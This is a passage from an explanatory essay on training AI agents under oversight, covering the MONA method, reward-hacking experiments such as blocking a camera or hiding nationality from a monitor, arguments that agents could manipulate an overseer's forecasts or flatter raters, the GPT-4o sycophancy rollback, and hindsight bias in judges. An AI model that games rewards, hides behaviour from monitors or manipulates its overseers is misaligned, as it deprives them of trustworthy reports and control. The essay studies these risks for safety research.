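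In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that later reward can shape an earlier step than that the monitor made the agent hide the behaviour.

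The easy task also helped the MONA agent score well. Its training never rewarded a summary for being useful to the later decision. Lindner told Filan that this did no harm because the applications were short and the summaries could be any length, so the agent could repeat nearly everything that seemed relevant. He would expect its decisions to get worse with long applications and a word limit on summaries, unless the overseer also rated how complete a summary was. Filan also wondered why the agent didn't learn to use traces of nationality that might get into a summary by chance. Lindner guessed that the training wasn't strong enough and said that stronger training might still teach the agent to use them.

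### Longer horizons and a less reliable overseer

Language models were too hard to train on long tasks, so the researchers studied such tasks in Camera Dropbox, where an agent moves on a 4 × 4 grid for at most 50 steps. In the main version, a program calculates the best action for any chosen horizon without a neural network, so the researchers could vary the horizon from 1 step to the full 50. To simulate an overseer, they worked out how an agent that pushes in only one block would act and used its expected future reward as the approval.

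With a horizon of 1, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one block as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera when it started in positions where this hack was quickly rewarded, and eventually it did so from every starting position.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval. Agents with short horizons now often failed at the task, because they had little else to guide them. A longer horizon made up for this by letting the agent see some of the real reward. The horizon needed to discover the hack hardly changed, so agents still did the task without hacking over a range of horizons. Lindner gave 5 to 15 steps as an example, and was surprised by how little the errors hurt.

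An agent trained without the overseer's approval needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it hacked less than an agent trained with very noisy approval. Larger grids made little difference. When the researchers changed the environment so that blocking the camera took more blocks, the agent stayed honest at longer horizons. A developer who doesn't know how complicated the possible hacks are can't use this result to choose a horizon and has to guess cautiously.

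Random errors in an overseer's approval are probably the least harmful kind. Lindner told Filan that dangerous hacks tend to be subtle, so even an overseer who judged at random would rarely reward the steps that lead to one. A consistent bias might be worse if it happened to favour preparations for a hack. Lindner considers it an open question whether such biases are common.

The researchers also trained a neural network on Camera Dropbox, averaging ten runs of each method. In their published data, the ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also trained an agent that always hacked to stop, in about as many steps as it takes to train one from scratch. This result is relevant to Filan's worry about what models try first, but the simulated overseer rated the hack below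 honest work, and Filan was worried about an overseer who rates them equally.

In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried versions of this but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the complicated training set-up for the lack of lasting collusion. Without it, the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

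### An independent follow-up

In March 2026 Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, released *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. He reran the version without a neural network and used DeepMind's published data to confirm the contrast between the trained agents, without retraining them. He also replaced the perfect simulated overseer with a learned one, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice.

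His learned overseer consists of two simple statistical models. One estimates how likely a move is to belong to the intended behaviour, the other how likely it is to belong to a hack, and the approval is the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer.

The lack of hacking may only mean that the agent had learned very little. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. He also asks whether MONA was restraining the agent or the learned approval was too weak to teach it anything, and his experiments can't settle this. The overseer is also better informed than the one MONA was designed for. Someone who trains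 a model to recognize a hack must already have examples of it, while MONA is meant for hacks that nobody can recognize.

His follow-up uses only the simplest of the three environments. Lindner told Filan that the main thing the team had hoped for but not achieved was a realistic demonstration. They had begun with much more complex coding and multi-agent tasks, but the language models of the time explored too poorly for any multi-step reinforcement learning to work. He accepts the criticism that nobody would build a coding agent the way they did. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, a reader asked for tests on tasks that the researchers hadn't chosen for being easy to hack. The team agreed that this would be valuable and expected it to be easier by then, but said that its core members had moved on to other work.

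### When to use it, and at what cost

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. They advised developers to first monitor their agents more closely and fix the hacks they find. They expect this to stop working as agents become more capable, and if a model shows signs that it could copy itself, they would assume that people will miss important hacks. MONA might then be necessary, though not sufficient.

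A developer might need MONA sooner if even rare hidden failures of a safety property are unacceptable and she doesn't trust her monitor to catch them. The authors compare training an agent against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Based on their loan experiment, they warn that developers who use a monitor's verdict as a reward, even in existing systems, shouldn't let rewards flow back through a whole task unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning.

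Farquhar and colleagues want each step to be safely smaller than any in which the agent could do unacceptable harm, which may be a severe limit for very capable systems. Lindner would choose the largest step that meets such a condition, because longer steps give the agent more room to find good strategies. He told Filan that an overseer might let a research agent work for an hour and judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging its result. He noted that ordinary chatbot training is already close to MONA, since developers usually train the chatbot on the rating of a single response. MONA would change training more for agents that do long tasks.

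The authors expect a MONA agent to score lower than an ordinary agent on the measure used in training. They say this is true almost by definition, because MONA doesn't maximize the total reward. Whether it also does worse by the standard the designers care about depends on how far they can trust that measure. In both language-model experiments, the MONA agent did what the designers wanted better than the ordinary agent, but the researchers had chosen those tasks because ordinary training would go wrong on them. Where the reward is exactly right, as in Go, MONA can only reduce performance, and it would probably have missed AlphaGo's move 37.

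Good approval also takes a lot of effort to produce, and Lindner thinks this may outweigh the computation MONA saves by not passing rewards backwards. But rewarding a good first step right away helps the agent discover it and then explore from a better position. He doesn't claim MONA would match what ordinary reinforcement learning might achieve with luck or a well-specified reward. He hopes for agents good enough for work such as AI safety research, with much less risk.

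That hope depends on the agent becoming better than its overseer. A reader of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues suggested comparing MONA with an overseer who chooses the actions herself. The team replied that the agents' true scores rose during training in both language-model experiments. In the loan task, the agent and its monitor started as the same model. In the coding task, the rater was stronger than the agent because only the agent had been told to program badly. Some feedback in both tasks also didn't depend on a model's judgement, such as whether a program passed its tests, so the experiments don't show how far an agent could surpass its judge through approval alone.

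The Go experiment Filan proposed, with a judge about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, would be a cleaner test. The judge's estimate of each position would serve as the approval for the move that led there. If that estimate were exactly the program's chance of winning from there, the result about experts would apply and the trained program would play at least as well as its judge. Filan also suggested letting the judge play a few moves ahead before rating, which would show how much a more careful overseer adds.

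## How an AI can win foresight approval for a bad action

An AI trained on foresight approval has an incentive to shape what its overseer expects an action to lead to. For example, if a judge rates a Go move by imagining the position ten moves later, an agent trained on her ratings has a reason to make that imagined position look good, regardless of how the real one turns out. An AI judged by results instead has an incentive to shape what the overseer will see afterwards. MONA's theorem does not rule out steering the overseer's forecast, since the agent still has an incentive to control the approval for its own step.

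Her rating can be split into the value the AI itself expects and her error, $e$:

$$F(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[V \mid s,a,K_A\right] + e(s,a)$$

Training on foresight approval rewards an AI as much for a point of overrating as for a point of value. If the factory's purchasing agent knows that the cheap supplier's parts will fail, it expects a value of −4 from the deal. The owner rates the deal 8, so she overrates it by 12 points. She correctly rates the sound contract 6. The agent gets two points more for the bad deal, and even more if it can write a proposal that makes her overrate the supplier further.

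### Ngo's argument about imagined outcomes

In his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that approval protects against this less than its supporters hope. When an agent sends an email, a developer using ordinary reinforcement learning can wait until the reply shows whether the email was a good idea before rewarding the agent. Under myopic optimization, the overseer has to rate the email immediately. Ngo thinks that to train a capable agent this way, she must predict the consequences of its actions and rate those, which brings back the problems of judging outcomes.

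He supports this with an equivalence. Let $M(s,a)$ be any rule for approving actions, $s'$ the situation that follows, and $a'$ any action available there. From $M$ one can build a reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

for which ordinary reinforcement learning has the same best strategy as myopic optimization has for $M$. Suppose the overseer rates an action 8 and would rate the best next action 9, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The constructed reward is 8 − 8.1 = −0.1. An ordinary agent credits the action with that −0.1 plus 0.9 × 9 from the next step, which comes to 8 again. Myopic optimization therefore doesn't rule out long-term planning, because an agent may have to plan a long way ahead to work out which action the overseer will rate highest.

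The equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with its own training. Ngo grants that if an ordinary agent could raise its reward at certain moments, it would learn to seek those moments out, while a myopic agent would mostly just use them when they arose. He doubts that an agent would discover such tampering by accident, since even basic precautions would make it hard. An agent can more easily start manipulating a person, because even slight manipulation can earn it slightly more reward.

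His example is an AI that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, so that no single step gives it room to manipulate anyone. It plans a book that succeeds as a novel but carries propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer reads the first paragraph and judges it by imagining how the book will continue. The propaganda she imagines sways her a little, so she rates the paragraph a little higher. Training then reinforces the AI's habit of planning to manipulate her.

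She might try to predict that the book will contain propaganda without imagining what it says. Ngo answers that to tell whether the propaganda would help the book sell, she has to analyse it closely enough to predict its effect on readers. A vaguer forecast would protect her, but he thinks it would be useless for training an agent on detailed work. If an AI building a rocket in simulation makes a particular bolt months before the rocket needs it, she can reward that choice only if her forecast includes the bolt. He expects engineering to depend on details more than persuasion does, so a forecast detailed enough to supervise the rocket's construction would usually be detailed enough to expose her to the propaganda.

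That last step is the weakest, because the propaganda has to persuade the overseer even when she only imagines it. A person imagining the rest of a novel will probably invent something less persuasive than a capable AI would write. The argument is stronger if a simulation generates the coming chapters for her, and Ngo points out that much training will take place in simulation, where this may be possible.

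The same shift can happen without any manipulation. *Non-myopia stories*, a blog post that collects arguments of this kind, describes an agent that adds features to a company's software. A programmer rates each feature by guessing how many users it would bring in. The agent learns to simulate the feature's release, count the users and choose features accordingly, so it optimizes for long-term growth even though it gets no reward after the current task. The company gets what it wanted as long as the programmer's guesses are good. Where they are consistently wrong, the agent learns to choose features the programmer would rate highly over ones that would bring in more users.

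### Shah's and Turner's replies

In a reply to Ngo's essay, years before he co-wrote the MONA paper, Rohin Shah agreed that myopic training needn't produce an AI that thinks only in the short term, but he thought it made mistakes less dangerous. A small error in a reward can make a catastrophic strategy the best one available, whereas a small error in approval rarely does. He cited an AI that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because the game rewarded it. A person rating its individual actions wouldn't have approved of the circling.

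Ngo argued that if the overseer approved of actions insofar as she expected them to lead to more berries, the agent would learn to gather power, since power helps in gathering berries. Shah said that the overseer would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo answered that a reward could penalize that too, if the overseer could notice it. Alex Turner argued that a dangerous strategy needs many separate approvals to coincide, which he thought unlikely. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't separate, because each rests on the same forecast of a good result.

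Turner's point holds better for an overseer who judges by habits and rules, such as refusing any action that takes money without permission, because a good forecast can't win her approval for breaking the rule. Ngo's point holds better for an overseer who judges each action by its expected result. Ngo and Shah agreed that their dispute was largely about whether people can rate actions in any way other than by estimating consequences. Shah also expected that overseers could be more intelligent than the agents they trained, which would let the overseers use other standards as well.

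### Whether training would find the bad strategy

Filan put Ngo's argument to Lindner, who agreed that a bad multi-step strategy could score highest under myopic training. But training may be unlikely to reach the highest-scoring strategy. In Ngo's story, the AI already plans far ahead and wants to manipulate its overseer. Training starts from a model that may do neither, and changes it a little at a time in whichever direction raises the rating now.

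Filan thought that small gains could still lead there, and invented an admittedly unrealistic case. An AI makes chemicals and a person rates them. One happens to be mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The person imagines taking it, feeling a bit woozy and giving it a thumbs-up. Since a future thumbs-up seems like a good sign, she gives it one now. A slightly more toxic chemical then gets a slightly higher rating, and training continues toward more toxic chemicals, although the AI never planned anything.

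Lindner could not say why this wouldn't work in the story. He asked how often the action rated best now would happen to prepare a later hack. Filan replied that it wouldn't be chance, because the chemical won approval precisely by preparing the hack. Lindner then said the problem was in the approval itself, because a future reward had leaked into it.

Training follows a path like this only if every small change along it raises the rating. If the fifth chemical makes the overseer suspicious, training stops at the fourth. She also has to count an imagined thumbs-up as evidence of a good result, which Filan called being "dumb in my head". Lindner expects a person to be more sceptical if a simulator shows her that she will take the chemical and then approve of it than if someone asks for her rating after she has taken it. Filan saw a drawback to that scepticism. If an AI proposes a strange but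 good business plan and the simulator predicts excellent results, an overseer who distrusts the prediction may reject the plan.

### The middle zone of knowledge

Filan concluded that an overseer is safest when she knows either very little or a great deal about a coming hack. If she doesn't foresee that the hack will produce a high reward, she has no reason to approve of the steps that prepare for it. If she foresees both the reward and the dishonest way of getting it, she disapproves. The danger is in between, when she correctly predicts a good-looking result but doesn't see what is wrong with how the AI gets it.

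In the earlier figures for Camera Dropbox, the first push of a block towards the camera scored 0.92 and the honest move scored 0.95. Suppose a reliable forecaster tells the overseer that this push leads to a total of 1.85 but doesn't mention the camera. If she rates by the forecast, the push scores 1.85 and the agent learns to block the camera, even under myopic optimization. If the forecaster also explains how the agent will collect the 1.85, she can refuse to approve the push.

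A better forecast can therefore make an overseer's approval worse, if it improves her knowledge of the result more quickly than her knowledge of how the AI would reach it. Lindner accepts that a prediction market, which MONA allows as a source of approval, could put the overseer in the middle zone, because some traders may foresee the high reward and bet on it. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post had a similar worry that traders might correctly guess that a series of steps will lead to whatever counts as a good outcome, without anyone understanding how.

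Filan's other examples involve plans that the overseer can't follow in detail. An AI might set up a corporate structure that she correctly expects to be profitable, but she doesn't foresee the sketchy dealings that the profits depend on. Or it might hand the work to something that optimizes on its behalf, such as a computer program, a company or another person. She can check the program's goal and predict that the program will achieve it, but she can't predict how. Lindner described this as approving in advance everything that serves the stated outcome, which brings the outcome reward back in. A rule against approving new optimizers would be hard to apply because, as Filan put it, even talking with your friends is a bit like making one.

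Lindner thinks the middle case, where an overseer predicts the future very well but misses that the path to it is bad, is less likely than either end. He struggled to think of examples apart from cases like the prediction market. But people often rely on forecasts without understanding the mechanism, as investors do when they trust a fund manager's record. An overseer who uses powerful forecasting tools on an AI's plans would be in a similar position. Lindner said his team had no general answer for how to design approval to avoid this.

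### An agent that learns to impress its judges

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, raised a simpler worry in the comments on the MONA blog post. He imagined using MONA to train a general computer-using agent on a trillion basic actions of about ten tokens (fragments of text) each. For each action, three models would spend 10,000 tokens debating how good it was, with one arguing for it, one against it and one judging. The judge would never see the real consequences. Kokotajlo asked whether the agent would learn to fool the judge with actions that look good but accomplish nothing.

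Shah thought that an agent as weak as the one Kokotajlo had in mind probably wouldn't hack its judge, and that a single human overseer, or perhaps a language model, could replace the debate. He expected ordinary mistakes. For example, an overseer who isn't paying attention might approve of clicking "Menu" when the agent should be booking a table. Because she sees the agent's past actions, she should approve of going back at the next step, and then of clicking "Book". The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. In the same exchange, Shah also suggested larger steps and recommended showing the overseer each action's immediate result.

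If the overseer sees that result, an agent can't earn approval for clicks that lead nowhere. This adds little to what the agent has reason to control, because MONA's theorem already includes the situation an action produces. It doesn't help when an action's first result looks fine but harm comes later, as with the contract with the cheap supplier. An agent that takes larger steps also has more room to arrange what the overseer sees at the end of each one.

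Another commenter proposed keeping a person in the training loop and telling her to reward steps she can understand. She would rate an inference she can't follow below several smaller steps to the same conclusion, even if the inference is correct. Models arguing for and against a step could point out, for example, that it looks impressive but only rephrases something the agent wrote 50,000 tokens earlier. The commenter admitted that a clever enough AI, or a long enough record, might confuse her so much that her ratings had nothing to do with success, but still thought that winning her approval dishonestly was clearly easier for the end result of a weeks-long task than for one step. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly accepts that a highly powerful agent can still exploit approval feedback, but expects myopic training to reduce the opportunities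 considerably.

### When a model predicts the approval

An overseer can't rate a trillion actions herself, so developers would train a model to predict her ratings, and the agent would learn to choose actions with high predicted ratings. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reported an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A predictor trained on a person's choices might learn a rule such as "she approves of whatever maximizes expected utility", with its own version of her values and how she makes decisions. This rule could fit all the ratings in the training data. The model might then predict that she would approve of an action that kills her, because that action scores highest under the learned values, which aren't quite hers.

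Christiano was unconvinced. Such a prediction would be plainly wrong, even comically so to a person, so he thought the question was how hard it would be for a predictor to notice that it was bad or at least uncertain. He allowed that this might look easy to us only because we are people predicting other people, but he still thought such errors were easy to avoid.

Christiano's reply is strongest for the most extreme actions. Predicting that the factory owner would approve of a supplier with a subtle fault isn't comical, and she may well approve of it herself. Two predictors can also agree on every action she has rated but disagree about unfamiliar ones. Carey's argument about search implies that the agent will tend to find the unfamiliar actions that its predictor overrates.

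*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which performance by a trusted standard first rose and then fell as training pushed harder against a learned reward. In the paper's own experiments, a learned overseer did not bring hacking back even when the agent looked four steps ahead, but the short training runs put very little pressure on the overseer.

### People who rate on the spot

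Chatbot training offers the best evidence on how often approval goes to the wrong responses, because people commonly rate a response before they can know what it leads to. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proved that when raters see only part of what an AI does, training on their preferences must, under certain conditions, produce an AI that makes its work look better than it is, spends effort on making a good impression, or does both. The chatbot in Liang and colleagues' simulated marketplace made its work look better than it was when it learned from immediate ratings.

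Later in 2024, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave participants a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After ordinary RLHF, the model convinced participants more often without being right more often, and they accepted more of its wrong answers, even though nobody had tried to train it to mislead. A rater with an hour and good tools would probably catch more errors, but companies that collect ratings in large numbers can't spend an hour on each one.

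The effect may also spread. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* cites research by Denison and colleagues in which language models progressed from sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) to subtler forms of tampering with their rewards.

This problem reached a released product in late April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but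 OpenAI released the update because its automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Those users were also judging on the spot, so their approval had the same weakness as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so training on their ratings would have reinforced the harmful advice.

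## Hindsight endorsement: what judging by results adds and where it misleads

The people who preferred the sycophantic model's advice rated it before they had acted on it. A month later, some of them might have fallen out with a friend because of it and changed their minds. Hindsight endorsement is based on their later judgment of whether the AI made the right choice.

An automatic outcome score, such as the profit on a deal or the winner of a game of Go, is a fixed function $G(o_T)$ of the recorded result $o_T$ and involves no human judgment. Hindsight endorsement, $R_T(s,a,o_T)$, is a person's judgment that also depends on the situation $s$ and the action $a$. If the factory's purchasing agent earns a profit by bribing an inspector, the score rises by the amount of the profit, but the owner can refuse to endorse the bribe. She can also forgive a loss that nobody could have avoided.

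An overseer who looks back can rate the result by how much good came of the action, or rate the choice by what the action was worth on average, given the odds at the time. When she rates the choice, she uses anything the result has taught her about those odds. For example, a man who bets his savings on a coin toss and wins made a bad choice, even though the result was good.

### What an overseer learns from the result

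Results can supply evidence that more thought beforehand could not. Before signing with the cheap supplier, the factory owner might think it equally likely that 5% or 50% of its deliveries will be faulty. If the first delivery is faulty, the probability that the supplier is the worse kind rises from 50% to 91%. She can now rate the deal lower and be more careful with the next proposal like it.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) explains when a result is fair evidence about a decision. Someone who doesn't know how many cards in a deck are red learns about the chance of drawing red from each card he draws, but he learns nothing about it if he knows the deck is ordinary and puts each card back. A result can also hint at what the decision-maker knew, when the judge can't find out any other way. Baron and Hershey think this use of results is especially justified when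 decision-makers have a motive to deceive their judges about what they knew, as with an AI that has seen a pattern in the failure reports and leaves it out of its proposal.

Judging by results also lets people credit choices that turn out better than they expected. After seeing a few muddled-looking delivery schedules work, the owner may start approving them in advance, just as Go players came to accept openings they had thought they could refute.

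Judging by results also exposes advice that sounds good but turns out badly. Liang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, companies train advisory chatbots on users' satisfaction with the conversation and don't ask whether the decision worked out. A rating given after a purchase depends much more on whether the product does what the buyer needed.

All this assumes that the AI doesn't tamper with what the overseer sees afterwards. Results can mislead her even then.

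### A gamble that usually pays

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action worth 4 and a gamble that pays 10 with 99% probability and loses 1,000 with 1% probability. The gamble is worth slightly less than nothing on average:

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = -0.1$$

An overseer who knew these odds would approve the safe action in advance. If she doesn't know them and rates each result, her ratings will reflect the risk only if a disaster happens during training. The chance that none happens in 50 trials is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. In that case every gamble has earned 10, so she rates gambling above the safe action, which earns 4, and the agent learns to gamble. If it then gambles 1,000 times in use, it will cause about ten disasters.

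In the other 40% of cases, the disaster appears at least once and lowers the gamble's average to −10.2 or below. The overseer then rightly prefers the safe action, although she thinks the gamble is much worse than it is.

Competition between agents makes this worse. Suppose a developer tests 100 agents that always gamble and 100 that always play safe, each 50 times, and keeps the ones with the best records. About 60 of the gamblers will have a perfect record and rank above every careful agent.

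Foresight has an advantage here because it can be based on knowledge from outside the trials. An engineer can use the properties of the metal to estimate how often a valve will burst, even if no valve in this factory has ever burst. The overseer can use the same knowledge in a hindsight rating, but only if she rates the choice and can ignore the good result.

### Harm that comes late or ends the judging

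If an agent signs one parts contract a week and the parts fail after a year, it will have signed 52 contracts before the first failure. The owner will then have to work out which of the agent's many decisions caused the failure.

Early ratings favour actions whose gains come before their losses. Suppose an action brings in 1 unit a year for five years and loses 20 in the sixth. Its total value is −15, but an overseer who rates it after five years will give it a 5 every time.

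Liang and colleagues' bound on this error is reassuring only when no single period can bring a very large loss. If each period's outcome could range from a gain of 10 to a loss of 1,000, the error after 50 periods, with $\gamma = 0.9$, could be as large as about 47, compared with less than 0.05 in the earlier example.

Some harm also can't be undone. If the agent publishes the factory workers' medical records, the owner's verdict will be correct, but it can only improve the agent's next choice. Without a simulation or someone else's experience to draw on, an AI trained on hindsight has to make a mistake before training can teach it to avoid that mistake.

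Judging by results can miss the worst harms because the people harmed may not survive to judge them. Suppose an app advises patients on the dose of a medicine. Its advice helps 99% of them, who rate it 10, and kills the other 1%, who never rate it. The average rating is 10, however many patients use the app. The company could ask hospitals or relatives what happened to patients who stopped replying, but a harm that left nobody to ask would never receive a bad rating.

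### Judges who know how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave about 370 students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description, while others also read that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false in most cases. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

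Students who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one group, students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, and students who thought the British had won gave it 57%. Students told of a British victory also put much more weight on a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

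A higher estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, since the result of one war is evidence about how such wars tend to go. Fischhoff allows for this, but the results of his other two experiments are harder to excuse. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still overrated it by 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome would answer, and those who knew it overrated it by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8.

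By 2012 hindsight bias had featured in more than 800 scholarly papers, in fields from medical diagnosis to labour disputes, according to the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012). Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have given mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. With 890 participants, it found a moderate average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The preprint *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. FORRT's page on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024. Both failed replications also studied symptoms of depression,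 so they may not be fully independent.

The bias in Fischhoff's set-up could therefore be anywhere from very small to moderate. His events were remote and his readers had no stake in them, so these experiments provide little evidence of how strongly the bias would affect an overseer whose agent has just lost her money.

A judge who sees the outcome may misremember what she used to think and be unfair to the past decision, yet still learn something that prepares her for the next one. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes earlier work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, who found that hindsight bias appeared together with better estimates for new objects of the same kind.

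### When the odds are known and the result still counts

Outcome bias is a separate error, in which a judge who knows exactly what the odds were still thinks better of a decision because it turned out well. Baron and Hershey tested for it by giving participants all the information the decision-maker had.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. When eight of the students were asked whether they ought to take the outcome into account, seven said no, but those seven still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

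Readers of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than he said. Baron and Hershey therefore had 40 people rate choices between simple gambles, and told them to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the results. In one case, a man gave up a certain \$200 for an 80% chance of \$300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision got 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings also fell when a man had turned down a gamble that would have paid off.

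Their last experiment most resembles an owner deciding how much to trust an agent. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for them both. One deck was half red, the other had an unknown mix of red and black, and a red card won each of them \$20. The classmate drew once from each deck, and either both draws won or both lost. The students then said whether they would let him choose again. When he had started with the unknown deck and won, 13 students became more willing and 1 became less willing. When he had started with it and lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Yet he had chosen better when he lost, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch to the half-red one, as he did, while a red card is a reason to stay.

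In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case in a preregistered online experiment with 692 people. Each person saw only one ending. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The experiment used only one scenario. Because no group rated the decision without knowing the ending, it is unclear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

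Only 44 people in the replication said that the outcome should probably or definitely not count, and even they rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success. Most of the others thought the outcome should count. Baron and Hershey's students held quite a different view, although people in the replication answered this question after they had seen the outcome and rated the decision. A developer who asks ordinary users to rate an AI's choices "in hindsight" can therefore expect most of them to rate the results and to think this is right.

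### How the law judges past decisions

Courts nearly always judge a decision after it has gone wrong. In a negligence case, American law asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, given what he knew or should have known before the accident. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is liable if the burden of a precaution, $B$, is less than the probability of the injury, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$:

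$$B < P \times L$$

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply this rule without being swayed by the accident. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides. In one version, a city was deciding whether to pay \$100,000 a year for someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case debris caught under it and caused a \$1 million flood. The precaution was worthwhile under Hand's formula if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. In the other versions, the city had decided against hiring anyone, the flood had happened, and a bakery was suing. The witnesses gave practically the same evidence in all versions.

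Only 24% of the students judging in advance would have hired the operator. Among those who knew about the flood, 57% held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge had warned some of these students about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. This made little difference, since 56% of them found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who got no warning.

The experiment has limits. The students decided alone, whereas a jury deliberates. A trial may also encourage people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does. Students who found the city liable gave about the same probability for the flood as students who would have hired the operator in advance, so some may have decided on liability first and picked a probability to match. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the people judging in advance could have been the ones in error, if people tend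 to underestimate dangers that haven't yet happened. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which judges showed the same effect in a criminal negligence case, so professional training doesn't seem to remove it.

Under the business judgment rule in American company law, by contrast, a court generally won't hold directors liable for a decision that lost money if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. The court looks at how they decided and mostly avoids asking whether the decision was wise. This protects directors who took a sensible risk and were unlucky, but also foolish directors who followed a proper procedure. An AI judged this way would have a reason to make the record of its reasoning look careful, as it would under foresight approval.

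Neither approach settles how to use the information in the result. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, courts have no systematic way of deciding when an outcome is evidence of how likely it was beforehand.

### Which errors average out

Training averages over many episodes, so errors that go both ways, such as those from luck, eventually cancel out, but slowly when disasters are rare. After 200 trials, the gamble's average result still has about a 40% chance of beating the safe 4, and after 1,000 trials about a 7% chance. If a disaster happens once in a million trials, a developer would need many millions of trials for luck to cancel out.

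Even then, the ratings have to reflect how bad the disaster was. Suppose the overseer gives 5 stars for a win, 4 for the safe action and 1 for the disaster. The gamble averages 4.96 stars and beats the safe action however long training goes on, because a loss of 1,000 lowers the rating by only four stars.

Outcome bias can also cancel out. Suppose a judge knows the odds but gives equal weight to the gamble's true value of −0.1 and to the actual result. She rates the gamble 4.95 after a win and about −500 after a disaster. Each rating is unfair, but over enough trials the ratings average to the true value.

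Hindsight bias doesn't cancel in this way. Fischhoff found that learning of an outcome roughly doubled its odds in the judge's mind. Suppose an overseer estimating the gamble's odds has the same bias. After a win, she puts the chance of disaster at about 0.5% and rates the gamble 4.9. After a disaster, she puts it at about 2% and rates the gamble −10. Since 99% of her ratings follow a win, they average about 4.8, which is better than the safe option's 4. This calculation stretches Fischhoff's result, because the outcomes he studied were much more likely than 1%, but it shows how a modest bias can lead an overseer to keep preferring a bad gamble indefinitely.

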